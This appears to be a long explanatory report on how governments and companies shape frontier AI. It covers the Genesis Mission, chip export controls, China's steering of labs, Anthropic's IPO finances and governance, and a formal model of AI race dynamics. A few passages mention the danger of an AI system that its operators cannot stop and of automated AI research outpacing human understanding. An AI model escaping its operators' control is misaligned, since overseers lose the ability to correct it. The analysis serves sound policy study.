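The US government's largest public attempt to build its own AI infrastructure is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025). Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The government owned the Manhattan Project's factories and bombs, whereas many of the AI models used in Genesis are commercial. The Department of Energy is connecting the models to its laboratories' supercomputers and datasets, and opening the combined platform to researchers. The department's stated goal, on its *Genesis Mission* site, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

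Companies were involved from the start. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. Meta is the only one of the five largest American frontier developers not listed. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which usually don't commit anyone to spending money, and some signatories had only expressed interest.

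In early 2026 the Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, declined to tell a reporter what the mission would cost, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies, but did not separate new money from existing budgets. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports a further $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners by November, and 297 research projects at 369 institutions.

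The partners made part of their contribution in credits for their own products. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported that Microsoft's $60 million consisted of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Google Cloud (2026) pledged $40 million in credits and AI tokens. Credits cost a company less than their list price and may turn researchers into regular customers.

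Federal funding is less secure than the headline figure suggests. Trump's order made the work depend on whatever money Congress provides. Gil told reporters that the mission needs more research funding from Congress and its own law to survive political changes, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, has warned that the administration's cuts would hurt the mission, pointing to billions of dollars in terminated grants and a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

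Trump's order gave the Energy Department 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the Genesis Mission platform working on at least one scientific challenge. The department presented the platform a month early, at a summit on July 22. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video that was played after several delays and left some of the audience slightly disappointed. In the video, a researcher chose a frontier model, generated an access key and started work without a separate purchase. Users can also reach laboratory datasets and simulation tools with a single login. Setting this up took the laboratories months of technical and administrative work.

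A common login removes an obstacle for scientists at hundreds of institutions, but a recorded video is weak evidence that the platform is reliable or speeds up research. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, reported a more concrete result. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that it said the platform had helped it design and test faster and more cheaply. The project also relied on supercomputer simulation and 3D printing, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from AI.

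Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first of the new supercomputers. OLCF, which runs it, lists more than 4,000 AMD chips. Each has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so Lux is roughly equivalent to 10,000 H100s. AMD paid part of the cost. Half the computing time goes to Genesis, and the other half to paying users and AMD's own development work. Converge Digest puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery, a later Oak Ridge machine, at $1 billion.

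Larger machines are planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Power Magazine gives 2027 as the target for Solstice. It would have the computing power of around 250,000 H100 chips, somewhat less than Colossus 1, the data center that SpaceX rents to Anthropic.

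OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 170 times that of Lux. Lux would need about four months at full capacity to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which OpenAI could have done in less than a day. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute and infrastructure in under seven weeks, as much as the entire federal commitment.

Genesis aims to help scientists, and much of its value may come from data and laboratory equipment, so it would be unfair to conclude from the comparison that it lost a race to build the best general model. But the comparison does show that even a program its founders liken to the Manhattan Project relies on companies for frontier models.

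### Buying commercial models

Military and intelligence agencies also rely on technology companies. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI for national security. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives military staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1.

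Intelligence agencies have used AI for more than office chatbots. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analyst's essay, cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks while Anthropic was withholding the model from the general public. The essay also says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

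These contracts give the government less financial leverage than their size suggests. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $200 million pays for about two days of compute. A government contract may matter more as an endorsement or as a way to win other public work. The agency may also come to depend on the company, because a model it has built its operations around may be hard to replace. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about how far a supplier can limit what such a customer does.

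The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry, but the military may still be able to use their models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army unit can run the models without the company's help. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

### Controlling chips, power and exports

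Governments have the most power over frontier AI when companies need their permission, as they do to export advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The US government extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, now the tightest constraint on Chinese chip production. The Netherlands controls an earlier step in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China.

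Smuggling has weakened US export controls on AI chips, and the rules have changed often. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Still, the controls have done more than any other government action to determine which companies can train frontier models.

Electricity is harder for a national government to control, at least in the United States. Data centers need local planning permission and a connection to the grid, and towns, states and utilities make most of those decisions. Quartz cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects over two years. The federal government can offer its own land and speed up its own permits, and the planned machines at Argonne are part of that effort. But it cannot simply overrule a town council, so local officials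 who want no data center nearby can hinder a national policy of leading the world in AI.

### How China steers its companies

The Chinese government can usually influence an AI company without owning it. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering", in which officials use plans, money, registration and access to computing to guide private firms.

China's leadership uses national plans to tell companies and local officials what it wants. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of 2025 calls for using AI throughout the economy. Local governments then compete to support projects that fit these plans.

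Much of the money comes through guidance funds, in which a government puts up part of the capital, raises the rest from state companies, banks and private investors, and buys stakes in firms that match its plans. The AI Index estimates that these funds have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. That averages about $7 billion a year, which is large compared with the $12.4 billion of private investment in Chinese AI in 2025 but small compared with the American total. The estimate covers many kinds of AI firms, so only part of the money can have gone to frontier models.

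China's guidance funds have a mixed record. Beraja and colleagues found in a 2024 study that the funds invested in firms with weaker track records than those private investors chose, but these firms then grew faster and private money often followed. Z.ai took investment from funds tied to several city governments in 2025, but DeepSeek, China's best-known laboratory, grew out of a hedge fund, so guidance funds do not explain its rise.

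China's registration process lets the state influence what AI models produce. Since 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has generally had to assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer draws 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the categories tested concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, so the process controls speech far more than dangerous capabilities.

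Chinese officials can also influence who gets compute and which chips they use. State companies build data centers and rent out capacity, which local governments subsidize. In 2025 regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that the training runs kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, using Huawei's for inference. If so, officials helped Huawei but delayed one of the country's best developers.

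Seizing a laboratory could do much more damage. The Cairo Review argues that leading Chinese developers depend on skilled engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and that a nationalized laboratory could fall behind if researchers left or managers had to answer to officials at every step. A government that took over a laboratory would get its chips and weights, but the weights would soon be out of date. To stay at the frontier, it would have to build the next model, and much of the knowledge needed for that is in the staff's heads.

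The threat that researchers will leave if a government seizes their company is weaker in China, which can make it hard for them to leave the country. In 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Keeping researchers in the country does not make them productive, however. Seizure also looks less self-defeating if a government mainly wants to use an existing model or keep others from using it. In a crisis, either aim could take priority over long-term progress.

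### Whether a secret state program could be ahead

Some people suspect that a government already has better AI than any company. The idea is worth taking seriously because governments have kept advanced technology secret before. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics did, and the government kept it secret until 1997. In 2012, the US agency that runs spy satellites gave NASA two unused space telescopes with mirrors as large as Hubble's.

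Frontier AI needs a great many chips, whereas the cryptographers needed little more than pencil and paper. Chip sales make a hidden fleet as large as Google's very unlikely, but a much smaller one could still train one large model. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, Grok 4's training run would take about 400 million H100-hours. A cluster of 170,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, could finish it in 100 days. Sales estimates are too rough to rule out a hidden purchase of that size.

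A secret program would need much more computing power to get ahead, because it would also have to run its own experiments. If final training took about a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, even reproducing a model from 2025 would take around 480,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, those chips would need about half a gigawatt, roughly eight times the 65 megawatts the NSA designed its large data center in Utah for. A state could split the hardware among several sites, but it would still have to get the chips from a handful of manufacturers and hide the cooling equipment from satellites.

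Staffing would be another problem. The normal US civil-service pay scale stops at about $197,000 a year, far below what AI companies offer leading researchers. A government could get around the limit by using contractors, but colleagues would probably notice if dozens of well-known researchers disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. A halt in publishing is a less useful clue today because AI companies also keep much of their research secret.

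Government purchases also suggest that the government has no secret model better than the commercial ones. The Energy Department's use of commercial models is weak evidence, since its scientists might not be cleared to know about a secret system. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is stronger evidence, because the NSA would be one of the agencies most likely to have a better model if one existed. It could still use Mythos as a cover or for comparison, but putting a company's engineers inside the agency would be an odd way to protect a secret model. Even the nuclear weapons laboratories buy commercial hardware openly. NNSA (2026) announced two supercomputers for Los Alamos that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips.

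China's capabilities are harder to assess from outside. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that a Chinese machine absent from earlier editions had become the world's fastest listed supercomputer in June 2026. Owners submit their machines to the list voluntarily, so a machine can be unlisted without being secret, and the ranking uses a test of scientific computing, not AI. Still, the machine's sudden appearance shows how incomplete public lists can be. China's shortage of chips makes a hidden lead less likely there than in the United States, because a secret program would have to take scarce hardware from companies that the government wants to succeed.

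A secret general model well ahead of the companies' best therefore looks unlikely in either country. An agency could much more plausibly get ahead of the public by receiving a model from a developer before release or by having spies steal the weights. Agencies probably have secret systems that beat any commercial product at narrow tasks such as analyzing intercepted signals, for which they have data that no company can get.

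## What companies and governments stand to gain or lose

Companies and governments control different parts of AI development, and each has its own reasons to speed it up or slow it down. An incentive is what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose from an outcome, such as money, votes, prestige or a prison sentence. Incentives can differ from an organization's stated aims and from the personal motives of the people who work there. Anthropic's stated aim is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and one of its incentives is to sell enough to pay for its data centers. An engineer there may work mainly out of curiosity.

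### Why a developer may take too much risk

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decider an externality. A simple model shows how externalities can lead a developer to take risks that are bad for society as a whole. Suppose the release of a new AI system would bring the world a benefit B, but with probability q it would also cause a loss L. The developer captures a share a of the benefit and bears a share b of the loss. If it considers only its own average payoff, it goes ahead when

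aB > qbL

For society as a whole, the release is worthwhile only when

B > qL

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing an AI system would bring the world $200 billion in benefits but carry a 5% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the release costs the world $300 billion on average. But the developer captures 20% of the benefit, or $40 billion, and would bear only 2% of the loss, or $200 billion. With a 5% chance of that loss, its expected loss is $10 billion, so it gains $30 billion on average and goes ahead.

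With these numbers, society should accept a risk of at most 2%, while the developer would accept up to 20%. The ratio between the two limits is a/b, which here is ten. If a and b were equal, the developer would make the same choice as society. If b were larger than a, the developer would be too cautious and might hold back a useful system.

Courts can raise b by making developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer that had to pay for the whole loss would refuse any risk above 0.4%. That is stricter than society's limit, because the developer would bear all of the loss but capture only a fifth of the benefit. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so liability deters it least from the largest disasters. A developer with $200 billion in assets would accept a risk of up to 20% whether the possible loss was $10 trillion or $100 trillion, because it could lose only $200 billion either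 way. Society's limit would fall from 2% to 0.2% with the larger loss, so the developer's limit would go from ten times society's to a hundred times.

Nobody knows what share of frontier AI's benefits and harms falls on its developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that AI developers also keep a small share. If so, a developer might invest too little in useful work, such as medical research, and still take too much risk of a catastrophe, because it would bear an even smaller share of the harm. Executives have a powerful reason for caution, since a global disaster would hurt them too and in the worst case kill them, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the total harm.

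The model also treats q as known, but in practice executives have to guess it. Someone who will become rich if the risk is low has an incentive to believe it is low. The model also leaves out rivals. A developer that expects a competitor to release a similar system anyway has less reason to hold back.

### What depends on continued growth

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its required filings show how much it depends on growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose even faster, to $17.5 billion, turning a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short contracts, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year deals.

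Anthropic's net losses make its business look worse than it is. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

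Anthropic's spending commitments put it under pressure to keep increasing its revenue. The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, that year's commitments would exceed the company's revenue.

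Anthropic has enough money for the near term. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Zinner reports that the company expects to net about $117 billion from its share sales. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, but less than a third of the full $895 billion in commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, who will be more willing to pay while Anthropic has one of the best models. Quarterly revenue growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%, partly because lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. A long pause in releases would therefore be very expensive. Anthropic could rent out spare capacity, but probably at a low price if the whole industry had slowed.

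Mowshowitz reads the filing as a bet on AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If that reading is right, Anthropic has a strong financial reason to automate its research. Automating it could make the technology harder to control, because people would have less time to understand each new system before it helped build the next.

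OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against revenue of about $13 billion that year. In early 2026 OpenAI reportedly gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest target valuation as $1.25 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its offering. Investors paying these prices are counting on profits far above today's.

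Big Tech companies can rely on income from other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. But AI threatens that business. In May 2025, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% in a day after an Apple executive testified that searches in Apple's browser had declined for the first time, and blamed AI. Alphabet therefore has a reason to spend heavily on AI even if its AI products earn little, because losing users to a rival's chatbot could cost it far more.

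The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain whichever developer wins, because they own the cloud infrastructure. They control the supply of compute if it stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, their costs fall and demand grows. They also profit directly from developers. In 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and it has since bought shares in Anthropic. Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, which made each stake worth at least $200 billion at the offer price.

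This argument is weaker if demand for AI falls overall, because Big Tech would then own expensive data centers with too few customers. Suppliers that also finance developers would lose more than sales. Broadcom, for example, sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a customer, a borrower and its investment.

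### What employees and founders own

Anthropic's employees also have a large financial stake in its growth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, estimates that their holdings are worth $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Individual holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early hires own $100 million or more.

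Most of this wealth rises and falls with the share price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counts about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. The options let holders buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 at the offering. Each $1 increase in the share price therefore adds about $2.9 billion to employees' wealth, or $550,000 per person on average. On the second day of trading, the price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, an average paper loss of about $4.5 million per employee.

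Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so more than half of their holdings will depend on the share price for longer. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has a large financial reason not to delay its release. But wealth also makes it easier to resign in protest, because someone with $10 million in the bank does not need the job. It is hard to know which effect is stronger.

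The seven co-founders own about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive to get richer, but a higher share price would still mean more money for causes they care about.

### What Anthropic's trust and founder share can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The purpose stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives directors legal protection if they turn down profits but rarely forces them to. Delaware law protects most decisions by informed directors with no conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to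 enforce the balance, so being harmed by a model doesn't by itself entitle someone to bring such a suit.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status. Any discount was too small to keep the initial public offering from being the largest to date, perhaps because investors do not expect the public purpose to cost them much.

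Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more concrete power. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, although one of the four choices needs further approval. The share has no claim on profits, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money by choosing directors willing to replace the chief executive or delay a model. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew and choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

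But the trust has to act through the directors it picks rather than run the company itself. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a board that in October 2026 had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacant seat that was the trust's to fill. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote. The trust could have secured its majority by filling the vacant seat.

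The trust may also lack specialist knowledge. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) lists its four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the people who would gain most from a higher share price can remove the main check on pursuing it. Outsiders cannot fully assess this check because the trust's governing agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque.

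The co-founders hold a different special share through a holding company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their ordinary stock, and they lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

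This arrangement protects Anthropic from a hostile takeover and from investors who want faster profits. Amazon and Google also hold mainly non-voting stock. But founders who do not answer to shareholders can be reckless as easily as careful, and neither special share provides money to cover expenses. A board determined to slow down would have to deal with suppliers, who have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, and with customers, who can leave.

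### What OpenAI's nonprofit can do

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it added a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the first investors) and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

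OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to sell shares in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Money was probably not their only reason, since the board explained its decision badly and many employees trusted Altman. Still, a board has much less power than its charter suggests if its staff can leave together for a rival, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem.

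In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release.

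These are real legal powers, and state officials can enforce some of them. But at the time of the change, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. Its shares pay for its charitable work, so delaying a profitable model would reduce what it can give away.

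### What governments want from AI

Governments want economic growth from AI, and the U.S. government may already depend on it. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates the benefit, because the United States imports much of the equipment. Even so, an administration that suddenly stopped data center construction would risk a recession.

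The effect on tax revenue is less certain. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax supplies about a tenth. AI would increase revenue if it made workers more productive, but could reduce it if it replaced them, because wages would become profits, which are taxed more lightly. In the short run, rising share prices raise tax revenue. For example, California's top income tax rate is 13.3%, so every $10 billion in taxable stock pay for Anthropic's employees could bring the state up to $1.3 billion.

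Governments can also seek a direct share of the profits. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and The Cairo Review reports that President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies the following June. A government that owned part of an AI developer would profit from the company's growth, even though it might need to restrain that growth as a regulator.

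Two countries can both become richer through AI, but they cannot both have the stronger military, so each has a reason to fear the other's progress. Armed forces also want to control the systems they rely on. The Cairo Review predicts that once AI becomes central to cyber operations or targeting, a state will demand assured access and the power to override a supplier. A government may therefore want its companies to develop AI quickly, but not independently of the state.

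Elected leaders also have to win votes, often within a few years. Voters notice new jobs, lost jobs and data centers near their homes, but they seldom notice a disaster that the government prevented. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. AI safety resembles preparedness because voters rarely see the harm it prevents. Public anger can still make caution popular, and Axios noted in June 2026 that Democrats were paying attention to growing populist discontent with AI.

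Leaders of one-party states have less to fear from elections than from losing control, which AI can help them keep. In a 2023 study of China, Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao found that local protests led police to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Elected governments also use surveillance, as the NSA's phone records program showed, but courts, journalists and opposition parties can hold them accountable for abuse.

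AI can also endanger a ruling party. Chatbots can repeat forbidden ideas, and mass unemployment caused by AI could lead to protests. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese planners speak of "coordinating development and security", and their rule that military AI be "safe, reliable, controllable" reserves final authority for the state. A party that depends on control has good reason to fear an AI system that its operators cannot stop. But it also has reason to punish officials who report embarrassing problems, so it may learn of such a system too late.

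The externality model applies to governments too. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it received half the benefit of a release and bore a quarter of the loss, it would accept up to twice the risk that is best for the world. In the example above, that would be 4%, far less than the developer's 20%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that most countries will be unable to afford frontier training if costs keep rising. They may gain little from faster development and still suffer in a global disaster, so they have more reason to favor caution.

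### How far incentives explain behavior

A company can act against its financial interests because its leaders believe they should, its employees insist on it, or the law requires it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, even though this put more than a $200 million contract at risk. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a project to analyze military drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract expire. Anthropic also tries to hire people who care about more than money. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

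Each of these examples has a less flattering explanation. Refusing a military contract can attract employees and customers, which may have made it worthwhile. Candidates can guess which answer an interviewer wants. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, after its rivals had moved closer to the military. OpenAI's restructurings also gave investors more of what they wanted.

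Competition for money can produce this pattern even when nobody is greedy. A developer that turns down revenue has less to spend on its next model, so over time the companies at the frontier will tend to be those that accepted the money. A founder who believes that rivals are less careful also has a moral reason to move faster.

Incentives predict the industry's direction over several years better than they predict one company's choice in a single dispute. They are also likely to matter more as AI development gets more expensive. OpenAI could afford to cap its investors' returns in 2019, when it was small, but gave up the cap once it needed far more money.

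## How competition affects safety

Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster and accept more risk because a rival may develop advanced AI first. They add to the problem of externalities. A developer that would suffer all the harm from a disaster has good reason to be careful when it has no rivals, but it may take less care if it fears losing to one.

### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

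c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 that chooses a safety level of 0.2 and scores 0.5, and the world then faces an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity in this sense, even if it does not hate its rival, and so does a government that expects a rival to use AI against it.

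Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The runner-up's AI would then work safely with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth almost s − D. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking therefore pays when

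s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. If the leader takes more precautions than D/e, the runner-up has a reason to overtake. If it takes fewer, it only makes its own victory more dangerous. So it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2 to catch up, and winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by trying to catch up. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning that way would have been worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from losing.

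With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. To catch up, the runner-up would have to give up all precautions. Disaster would then be certain if it won, so winning would be worth nothing to it.

Nobody knows how to convert a real developer's lead into a value of D, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful results are that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and that a given lead provides less safety when the teams care more about who wins.

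### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2, for example, the gap averages 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. The race is therefore usually closer when there are more teams, and the winner is less careful.

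What the teams know also matters. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and the highest enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous because teams can then see when it is close. A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race or only add danger without changing the result. With two teams in this example, that uncertainty keeps both fully safe. If they know both capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the gap is below 1, which happens three-quarters of the time. Otherwise the leader stays fully safe, as it would have without the information.

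This result has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if they know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own, though it is lowest, at 50%, if they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

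Today's developers are closest to the last row of the table, because public test scores and frequent releases give each a rough idea of its rivals' progress. The model doesn't imply that developers should keep everything secret, because it covers only information about capability. Information about precautions may have the opposite effect, since a developer that can see a rival being careful has less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement would need.

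### What the model assumes

Several assumptions drive these results:

- One team wins everything. Today several developers sell similar models, so coming second still pays, which makes enmity lower and the race safer.
- Each unit of safety costs one unit of speed. In practice some precautions cost almost nothing, and some make the product better.
- Teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to estimate it, and a developer that is too optimistic may take a large risk while believing it is small.
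- Every team treats a disaster as a total loss. A real developer may bear only a small part of the harm, in which case it would be less careful than the model predicts.
- Each team chooses once, with no agreements, courts or regulators. Developers in fact make such choices repeatedly, so they can reward or punish each other's conduct.
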